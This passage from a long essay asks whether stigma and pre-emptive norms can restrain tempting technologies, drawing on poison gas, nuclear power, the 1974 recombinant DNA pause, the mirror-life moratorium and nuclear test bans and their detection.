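In the first two rows, the temptation, B − C, is 40. A stigma of 50 outweighs it only if the chance of exposure is above 80 percent, so a norm can fail simply because the work is easy to hide. Even if exposure were certain, the stigma in the third row would have to be almost 19 times as strong to stop the actor.

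Stigma changes the outcome only when temptation is above zero but no greater than qS. Sceptics think that in nearly all the famous cases temptation was zero or less, so the actor would have stopped anyway. Their opponents think it was often positive. The record of who built what can't settle this disagreement, because the technology goes unbuilt whether the actor wasn't tempted or resisted temptation. A sceptic who treats the absence of a technology as proof that nobody wanted it is arguing in a circle, and Maas similarly warns that later observers tend to dismiss rejected technologies as useless. Evidence of temptation has to come from other sources, such as budgets, prototypes, internal documents or what people said before the norm took hold.

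The inequality applies only to stigma, since people who hold a true taboo will refuse even if the work is completely secret. They may be common in a profession, but a government that wants the technology only needs to find enough people who don't share the taboo.

### The number of actors

So far this has concerned a single actor. If N actors are able to build a technology and each independently has a chance p of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one does is

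1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1 percent, the chance of at least one violation is about 5 percent for 5 actors, about 50 percent for 69 and over 99 percent for 500. To keep the risk at 5 percent with 500 actors, a norm would have to limit each actor's chance of breaking it to about 1 in 10,000. The risk also grows over time. If the 1 percent is a yearly chance, the chance of at least one violation within 50 years is 92 percent even with 5 actors.

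The formula comes from work on a slightly different problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each must estimate whether the action would do good, and the estimates contain random errors. The member with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, because it takes only one to act. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the errors, each member has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it good. With four members, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent.

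Here p is the chance of an honest mistake, whereas in the case of stigma it is the chance that somebody breaks the norm for gain. Honest people may change their minds if they share information or notice that everyone else has declined, but neither will stop someone who knows the action is harmful and expects to profit. A profit-seeker may respond to the threat of lost standing, while someone who believes they are saving lives may put up with the disgrace. A norm against building something has to restrain both kinds of people.

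The number of capable actors depends largely on how hard the technology is to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Even if the American government managed to ban nuclear physics, some of the dismissed students would work out why, and a few would tell others to impress them. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom attributes this to luck about the physics. Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion from his survey of bans. They tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail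 when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

The arithmetic's weak point is its assumption that actors decide independently. If all 500 would break the norm in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of a violation falls back to 1 percent. Shared rules and mutual observation bring the chance closer to that figure. But shared circumstances can also make every actor more likely to break the norm at the same time. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might support an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb, confided in colleagues and, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, set off the British bomb project. Other scientists with the same scruple would have had the same reason to abandon it that month.

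One remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is a norm under which people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. They cite American microbiologists who in 1974 agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) and did so until participants at a conference the following February agreed on safety guidelines. But the temptation to break the agreement was modest, because the halt lasted less than a year and the scientists could expect to resume their work.

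### Norms change what people want

The sceptics' most doubtful assumption is that temptation is a fact about the technology that exists before anyone approves or disapproves. Korzekwa attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety regulation, which public opposition helped to bring about. A sceptic could cite an honest estimate today that nuclear power isn't worth the money as proof that nobody was tempted, but the cost in the inequality would already include the effect of earlier disapproval.

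Disapproval also reduces the research that would make a technology attractive. Sandberg observes that bans affect research and commercial development more than the technologies themselves. Decades of drug prohibition left illegal drugs widely available but drastically reduced scientific study of their use. If a technology needs a long period of respectable research before it offers much benefit, people may never be strongly tempted to break a norm against it. This doesn't apply to a technology that is already close to being useful.

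Temptation also depends on what people expect others to do. In Grace's game, where building might destroy both players, neither is tempted to build if both trust a norm against it, even without any punishment. A sceptic would be right that neither player wanted to build, but the norm is the reason they didn't want to.

This reply shows that stigma could have worked earlier even if temptation is low today, but it doesn't show that it did. Someone who credits the norm has to find the point at which disapproval raised the technology's cost or lowered its expected benefit, as Korzekwa tries to do with nuclear construction. Otherwise they can use the norm to explain any outcome, which is as unhelpful as attributing every outcome to a lack of temptation.

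Critics of Mechanize make a broader objection. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, accepts that technological forces are powerful but argues that other factors matter and that people have steered technology before. Kulveit argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity could become better able to act deliberately as a whole, so its past failures to coordinate need not continue. This is possible, but it is a hope about future institutions and gives little help to someone trying to restrain a technology with existing ones.

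### The value of delay

Even if somebody eventually builds the technology, delaying it may be worthwhile. Suppose again that 5 actors each have a 1 percent chance per year of breaking a norm. On average, the first violation comes after about 20 years. If stronger stigma reduces each actor's chance to 0.1 percent, the average wait becomes about 200 years. The norm eventually fails and the completion conjecture holds in both cases.

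Delay is most useful when it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom allows that the consequences of developing every possible technology may depend on that order. Sandberg points out that people could in principle have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. He argues for what he and Bostrom call differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and delaying those that increase it. A norm that lasts 30 years could be enough if a defense takes 20 years to develop.

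Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay or regulate a technology with large and immediate advantages, though they think nobody can prevent it. They still oppose delaying full automation because they expect automation to bring cures that would greatly extend billions of lives, and people who die in the meantime would miss them. This objection is about the harm delay would do, and it has much less force against delaying a weapon than against delaying a medicine. Sandberg favors delay in principle but puts more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing dangerous ones, partly because none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

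## The view that a taboo needs a disaster first

Some people accept that stigma can restrain a tempted actor, but think it forms only after a technology has done visible harm. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale before most of the world came to regard it with horror. The nuclear taboo took shape only after Hiroshima, and public fear of fallout helped bring about the first nuclear test ban. If this view is right, campaigners who want a taboo on something nobody has built can do little except prepare for its first accident.

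That accident might not have to be very large. It could be a warning shot, a harmful event well short of catastrophe that shows people what a technology could do. Nuclear power has had several accidents of different sizes, so it is a good case for studying their effects.

### Nuclear power after its accidents

In *Risk, Media and Stigma* (2001), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and Howard Kunreuther collected research on what they call technological stigma. People avoid a stigmatized product, place or technology even when the danger to them is small. The stigma often begins with an accident that receives heavy news coverage. Slovic, a psychologist, had earlier found that people's sense of a risk depends on much more than the expected number of deaths. They worry most about hazards that they dread (because the harm would be catastrophic or outside their control) and hazards that seem new and poorly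 understood. Radiation fits both descriptions. People take an accident involving such a hazard as a sign that worse is coming, which Slovic called its signal value. A train crash may kill far more people but change very little, because people think they understand trains.

His main example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A reactor partly melted, but it released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. It still led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and enormous costs for the whole industry. The 1986 Chernobyl accident was much worse. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and contaminated large areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy closed its plants. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany quickly shut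 eight of its 17 reactors, and closed the last three in 2023. AI Impacts argues that Chernobyl made a strong case for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should end altogether. A warning shot can evidently produce a much broader stigma than the accident justifies.

The timing of opposition to nuclear power fits the disaster view less well. AI Impacts dates the regulations and public opposition that made American plants more expensive to about 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. Austrians voted in November 1978 not to open a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it has never operated. France kept building reactors after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. So Austria did not need a reactor accident to reject its plant, and two accidents were not enough to stop France from building more. A defender of the disaster view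 could reply that people already feared nuclear power because of the bomb, which is probably true. But if a disaster involving one technology can create a stigma against another, the view becomes more plausible and also harder to test.

Opponents of nuclear power still often cite Fukushima, and opponents of deliberate infection trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts suggests two explanations, which could both be true. These events may have caused the opposition, or people who oppose something for other reasons may cite a memorable event to support their case. Tuskegee fits the second explanation better, because the researchers withheld treatment and did not infect anyone. Germany fits both. Its government had agreed to phase out nuclear power about ten years before Fukushima and then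 postponed the closures in 2010, so opponents had already come close to winning the argument when the accident settled it.

### Poison gas and the ban that came first

Governments first banned poison gas 16 years before the first major attack. Gas looks like the simplest case of revulsion following harm because governments banned it again in 1925, after armies used it in the First World War and people were horrified.

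According to Nonproliferation eLearning, Russia, a largely agrarian country, called a peace conference at The Hague in 1899 because it feared what industrialization would do to armaments. The delegates failed to limit armaments in general, but they agreed not to use projectiles made for "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). No army yet had such shells as a standard weapon. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, argues that this is largely why the ban passed, since the delegates wanted something to show for the conference and cared little about a weapon that nobody had. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that without such shells nobody could know whether they would be crueler or more decisive than other weapons.

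The ban covered only use, so every country was free to develop gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium. The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that the Germans "evaded or violated" the declaration. "Evaded" may be the more accurate word, because the declaration applied to projectiles and a cylinder isn't one. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which plainly were projectiles. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the war, about one in a hundred of the military dead.

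Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the gas taboo, doubts that the horror of these attacks explains what followed. Some soldiers remembered gas with terror, but others described it with indifference, and in Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* the soldiers find tanks more horrible. As armies learned to protect themselves, many soldiers grudgingly accepted gas as part of modern war. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been injured by gas, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, called it one of the most humane weapons of all. If the disaster view were right, we would expect the people closest to the attacks to have been less accepting of gas.

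People condemned other weapons when an army used them in particular ways, such as against civilians or the wounded, but they argued over any use of gas, even against enemy soldiers. Price attributes this difference largely to the 1899 declaration, which had already set gas apart before armies broke it in the war. At the naval conference in Washington after the war, the American general Amos Fries wanted to treat gas like shells and aerial bombs and forbid it only against cities and noncombatants. Governments chose a broader ban instead. The treaty of Versailles repeated the earlier prohibition, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 extended it to bacteriological weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The protocol still left countries free to make and store gas.

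The rarity of gas then protected the norm. Few civilians had encountered gas during the war, so they never got used to it as they later did to bombing, and it remained as frightening as a new weapon. Fear of retaliation did much to stop Hitler from using gas on the battlefield. But when the US Senate debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, speakers cited his restraint as a sign that gas must be especially bad. Price also has evidence against Watts's suspicion that armies gave up gas because it was not very useful. In the Second World War, the American general Alden Waitt judged it the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves.

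One good reason not to credit the 1899 declaration with too much is that the same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and no taboo on bombing followed. Aircraft soon proved far more useful than gas, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does show that a pre-emptive ban can have almost no lasting effect. Bombing is an equally difficult case for the disaster view, because people grew used to it even though it killed vastly more civilians than gas did on any battlefield. Harm seems most likely to produce a taboo when it is shocking and then stays rare. Price's history makes it doubtful that the First World War alone could have created the gas taboo, but it can't show that the taboo would have formed without the war.

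### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

The taboo against poison gas came after both a prohibition and a disaster. Molecular biology has a case with no disaster. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer.

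In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of work. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a third kind, adding ordinary animal DNA to bacteria, they only advised caution. The pause therefore did not cover all research on recombinant DNA, and many biologists could carry on with most of their work. No violation of the pause has come to light.

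About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous germs, remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned these ideas into detailed rules for its grantees.

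The rules soon came under pressure. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. A year later another team produced human insulin in bacteria, which showed that the field could make money. The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978 and exempted most experiments over the next few years. It had scientific reasons to do so, since no accident had happened and mice exposed to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not become infected. But the danger came to seem smaller at about the same time as the commercial prospects improved, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the NIH's decisions.

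Asilomar is good evidence that people can agree on a norm, and keep it for a while, without a disaster. But it's poor evidence about taboos, because the scientists weighed risks against benefits from the start, intended to resume the research, and attached no stigma to the field. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA.

### Mirror life

Biologists are now attempting something closer to a permanent prohibition, on the creation of mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Existing life can't evolve into one, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but a laboratory might eventually make one.

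For years, some scientists wanted to build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a few researchers pointed out the dangers as early as 1992, but funders continued to see the cells as an interesting challenge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and European funders supported related work. Common Dreams reported that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working on a mirror cell until she changed course in 2023.

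In December 2024 she and 37 others published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems might fail to stop a mirror bacterium because they recognize molecules largely by their shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could find enough food, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Engineers could make it depend on an artificial nutrient, but others could remove this safeguard fairly easily once the organism existed.

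The 38 signatories came from ten countries. They included the geneticist George Church, the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Craig Venter, who had led the private effort to read the human genome. Some had themselves had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They asked that nobody permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders declare they would not pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of the chemical building blocks. They recommended no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and may make good drugs.

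This is a norm, and some scientists may by now attach a stigma to breaking it. It isn't a taboo in the strict sense, because the signatories reached it by comparing risks with benefits and said that compelling evidence could change their minds.

The people who might have built mirror bacteria responded quickly. Some of the campaigners wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with this goal had stopped. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) also said they knew of nobody pursuing it. They reported that a German government committee on biological safety had examined the analysis and supported its main findings. Relman had signed the original warning, so he is not an outside observer. At a 2025 meeting, again at Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed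 that it would not pose severe risks.

Institutions have been slower and less uniform. Ireland found that by February 2026 several American funders had ruled out paying for mirror life or work that would enable it, while Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to a list of subjects that could be misused. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. No major scientific body had declared one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who thought a promise not to do research aimed directly at mirror life was a simple thing to ask. In March a scientific advisory board to the UN secretary-general called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

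The US National Academies did not take a side. They held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of a fund that some of the *Science* signatories advise. Their record of the discussion, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists points made by individual speakers and states that these are not a consensus. Several speakers thought the evidence about the threat was thin, and one thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

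The firmest official action so far came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Institutions that take federal money must also report such research when somebody else pays for it. But the policy doesn't forbid private work, which would require a new law, and it mostly exempts design done purely on computers. The footnote might support the view that a taboo needs a disaster first. The wider rule probably owes a good deal to covid and the suspicion that the virus came from a laboratory, so the stigma that an earlier disaster attached to other research may have helped bring about the restriction on mirror life.

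### The dissent over mirror life

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also questioned the value of raising an alarm so early.

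Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, offers the fullest dissent. Zhu (2025) agrees that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but thinks the danger is remote. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components. He adds that some of the sugars in living things vary in handedness, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. He compares a moratorium on basic research today with banning alternating current long before the electrification of cities, or molecular cloning long before anyone used it to make insulin. Mahan had objected to the gas ban on similar grounds. The cloning example is an odd choice, though, because biologists did pause some cloning experiments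 in 1974, and bacteria were producing human insulin four years later. A short, narrow pause evidently need not hold back research much, though a long or broad one might.

Zhu would rather wait for a checkpoint, the first time somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He expects a mirror cell to be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to act. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of plan in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, arguing that there are few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. Zhu's checkpoint may also be nearer than he expected. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from nonliving components, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits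 Times' article doesn't count it as alive, so it probably falls short of what Zhu had in mind. But people would have to decide when the checkpoint had been reached, and some would have a reason to say it hadn't.

The most practical disagreement concerns the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror-image drug candidates in large numbers. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, and he thinks it would probably speed up drug discovery drastically. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. At the National Academies' workshop, even Ellington suggested that this might be the place for a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. As a sceptic about stigma would expect, scientists agree fairly easily to forbid the mirror cell, which nobody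 is known to be building, but disagree about the ribosome, which Zhu's group badly wants.

### Whether these were easy cases

Both norms began in small communities. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and a large share of their scientists could fit in one conference center. Zhu counts dozens of groups that work on mirror molecules, but a mirror bacterium would need far more money than most of them have. Cuéllar and colleagues expect one to take ten years or more, though they estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might bring it sooner. At that price a handful of funders can block the work. This barrier may not last. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Church told *Harvard Magazine* that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published research.

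How far off the reward is probably matters even more. Mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, and their clearest use would be to manufacture molecules that chemists can already make by other means. The scientists who gave up the goal lost a fascinating project and perhaps some grants, so the temptation to continue was real but small. In 1974 the benefits were closer, and biologists held back for only seven months. Noema quotes John Glass, another of the signatories, who could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained. No such company has tested the norm yet. Kalra and colleagues also expect that some actors might reject the scientists' warnings or hope for a controllable weapon.

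It is less clear how much it helped that people can easily picture the harm, an infection that no immune system can fight. Many of the signatories were experts who understood infection very well and still began as doubters, and by their own account a detailed analysis persuaded them. A vivid picture probably matters more for persuading politicians and the public, most of whom have not yet had to consider mirror life.

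It also helped that the warnings came from people who could have done the work. Adamala abandoned her own mirror cell, so it was harder to accuse her of ignorance or of envying a rival than it would have been to accuse an outsider who objected to the project.

Both cases contradict the claim that restraint always needs a disaster first. But neither shows that a pre-emptive norm can hold against a strong temptation, because one ended before the profits arrived and the other is less than two years old.

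### Four questions that divide the three views

The three views disagree about the same few facts, and each historical case can supply evidence on at least some of them.

1. Was anyone tempted? Sceptics expect to find that actors who held back had little to gain, while those who believe in early stigma expect to find that some gave up a technology they wanted.

2. Can the act be seen? Stigma is weak against work that is easy to hide, unless insiders report it. A disaster may reveal hidden work, but by then the norm has failed to prevent it.

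3. Does the norm survive a violation? The ban on gas did, in the sense that governments renewed and widened it after the war. A violation may strengthen a norm if others punish it or if it ends badly. If the violator profits and keeps the profit, others have a reason to follow.

4. Is a disaster needed? A single clear case of lasting restraint without one would refute the strict version of the claim, provided that somebody was tempted. The ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before any army had used such weapons widely, is a candidate. If a disaster merely helps, it matters how large it must be and whether a disaster with a related technology will do.

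## Nuclear tests, biological weapons and the question of visibility

Governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons development by banning test explosions, which outsiders can usually detect, without restricting most other work. States have mostly kept to this ban, at least since the 1990s. The ban on biological weapons is broader because it covers development itself, but governments never agreed on a way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it for almost twenty years.

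### Fallout and the first moratorium

The campaign against nuclear testing grew out of an accident. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT), but it reached 15 because part of the lithium in the fuel reacted in a way they had not foreseen. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and by August 1955 more than 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

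After Bravo, the number of tests rose every year until 1958. Protest continued because people found evidence of harm nearer to where they lived. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, so it passes from grass to milk and then into children's bones. In late 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure strontium-90. Campaigners could then show parents what was in their children's teeth, whereas most campaigners against an unfinished technology can only forecast its harm.

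The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing in November 1958, just after they began talks on a ban. They had hurried to finish their tests first. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests in 1958, up from 55 the year before. Each country announced its own halt, without a treaty or inspectors. The moratorium held for almost three years, though France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

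At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and did so almost at once. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. Few outsiders knew of these preparations, although the whole world could detect the tests themselves. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks, and 1962 is still the record year, with 178 tests.

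### The ban that moved testing underground

In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article by an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, credits the treaty to protests about health and the environment. The movement has a reason to credit protest, but the treaty's terms support the claim, since the governments gave up the tests that spread the most fallout and still allowed underground ones.

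Verification explains the terms of the 1963 test ban treaty as well as public fear does. Each side could detect an explosion in the air from outside the other's borders, but might mistake a small underground test for an earthquake without an inspection of the site. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They couldn't agree, so they banned only the tests they could detect without inspectors. Those were also the tests that people feared most, so we can't tell from the treaty whether fear or verification mattered more.

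The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. From 1964 to 1992 there were 1,433 tests, or about 49 a year, compared with about 21 a year from 1945 to 1958. France and China stayed outside the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The United Nations notes that a fully contained underground explosion emits negligible fallout. With most of the fallout gone, much of the public lost interest. The stigma had been mainly about fallout, so governments could avoid it by testing underground.

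### The comprehensive treaty

The next halt came with the end of the Cold War. In Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 tests at the Semipalatinsk site, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a mass movement against testing from 1989, and the republic closed the site in August 1991. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium that October. A year later the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt on a reluctant President George H. W. Bush, and President Clinton extended it. Britain had to stop too, because it tested in Nevada. France paused in 1992, but in 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight final tests. After riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine, France stopped after six. China's last announced test took place in July 1996.

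Negotiators in Geneva drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The negotiating body required consensus and India refused to join the consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Clinton signed it with the pen that President Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty.

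The treaty has never entered into force because it must be ratified by all 44 countries it names, which had nuclear reactors or other nuclear technology at the time. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratification is missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, when opponents doubted that the United States could keep its arsenal reliable without tests and that cheating could be detected. Rusten, an American arms control specialist, points out in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026) that countries that have signed are still legally obliged not to act against the treaty's purpose.

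| Period | Tests | Who tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–58 | 298 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1959–60 | 3 | France only |
| 1961–63 | 299 | Mostly the United States and Soviet Union |
| 1964–92 | 1,433 | All five early nuclear powers, and India once |
| 1993–96 | 13 | China (7), France (6) |
| 1998 | 4 | India (2), Pakistan (2) |
| 2006–17 | 6 | North Korea |

The totals come from the Arms Control Association's yearly figures, which count simultaneous explosions as one test.

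India tested once in 1974, then held back for 24 years. Many Indian strategists feared that the new treaty would close the option for good, and India tested again in May 1998. Pakistan followed 17 days after the first Indian explosions. The United States imposed sanctions on both but lifted most of them within about three years, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian fuel and technology. Both countries have since kept to voluntary moratoria. North Korea faced much harsher penalties, with UN sanctions that tightened after further tests, but kept testing until 2017. India in particular faced fairly mild consequences for its violation, yet the only country that clearly followed it was Pakistan, its neighbor and rival. A norm can evidently survive open violations if the countries that matter most to it don't treat them as permission to do the same.

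### How outsiders detect a test

The treaty organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built a worldwide monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force. By February 2026, 307 of its planned 337 facilities were operating, according to the CTBTO (2026). The stations use four methods:

- Seismic stations record waves in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides and produces strong compression waves, whereas an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other and produces stronger shear waves.
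- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where it travels so well that 11 stations are enough.
- Infrasound stations record air-pressure waves too low for people to hear, which reveal explosions in the atmosphere.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Xenon is especially useful because it reacts with almost nothing and can seep out of a sealed tunnel.

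The first three methods show when and where something happened, and the fourth can prove that it was nuclear. About two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006, a station in northern Canada picked up xenon.

Seismologists can estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude. For hard rock they often use a formula fitted to Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

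Here m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). A 10-kiloton explosion gives a magnitude of about 5.2. A 500-tonne explosion gives about 4.2, the same as thousands of natural earthquakes each year. The network can currently identify explosions of roughly 500 tonnes or more, about 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). It detected all six North Korean tests. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War had hoped to identify explosions of about 5 kilotons, ten times as large. Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at known test sites, where they can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate that this could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less.

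A country that wants to cheat can try to muffle the explosion. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tightly against the rock, which carries the shock away. In a "decoupled" test, the bomb goes off inside a large underground chamber and shakes the rock far less, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026). The best decoupling on record, in salt, made a test look 70 times smaller, according to a 2012 US National Academies study cited by Liang. In hard rock, the factor would be about 20 to 40. The tester couldn't know the figure in advance, and a mistake would reveal the test to everyone.

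Testing is therefore an unusual stage of development, because it happens at a known place and time, down to the second. A government can't pass off a 10-kiloton explosion as ordinary research. In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure is close to 1 for any test of that size, so whatever stigma exists applies in full.

The line is less clear for very small tests. The negotiators understood a nuclear explosion to mean a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes more than one further atom to split on average. If that average is k, N initial splittings become N × kⁿ after n rounds. After 100 rounds, the reaction has almost died out if k is 0.9, but has grown nearly 14,000 times if k is 1.1. The physical boundary at k = 1 is exact, but an experiment slightly above it may release no more energy than a firecracker, and distant instruments cannot detect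 which side of the boundary it was on. During the first moratorium, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out some 35 such experiments, which President Eisenhower's government had decided did not count as tests. None of them released as much nuclear energy as half a pound of explosive.

The United States has since accused Russia of similar work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* quotes a State Department report as saying that Russia had failed to adhere to the American "zero-yield" standard. In the same report, the department admitted that the United States did not know how many supercritical tests Russia had carried out, "if any".

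### Weapons without explosions

The test ban left several other ways to work on warheads. After 1992, American laboratories built some of the world's fastest computers to simulate nuclear explosions, and giant lasers that briefly reproduce some of the conditions inside one. Since 1997 they have also carried out subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium and show how it behaves, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rusten reports that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the arsenal needs no explosive tests.

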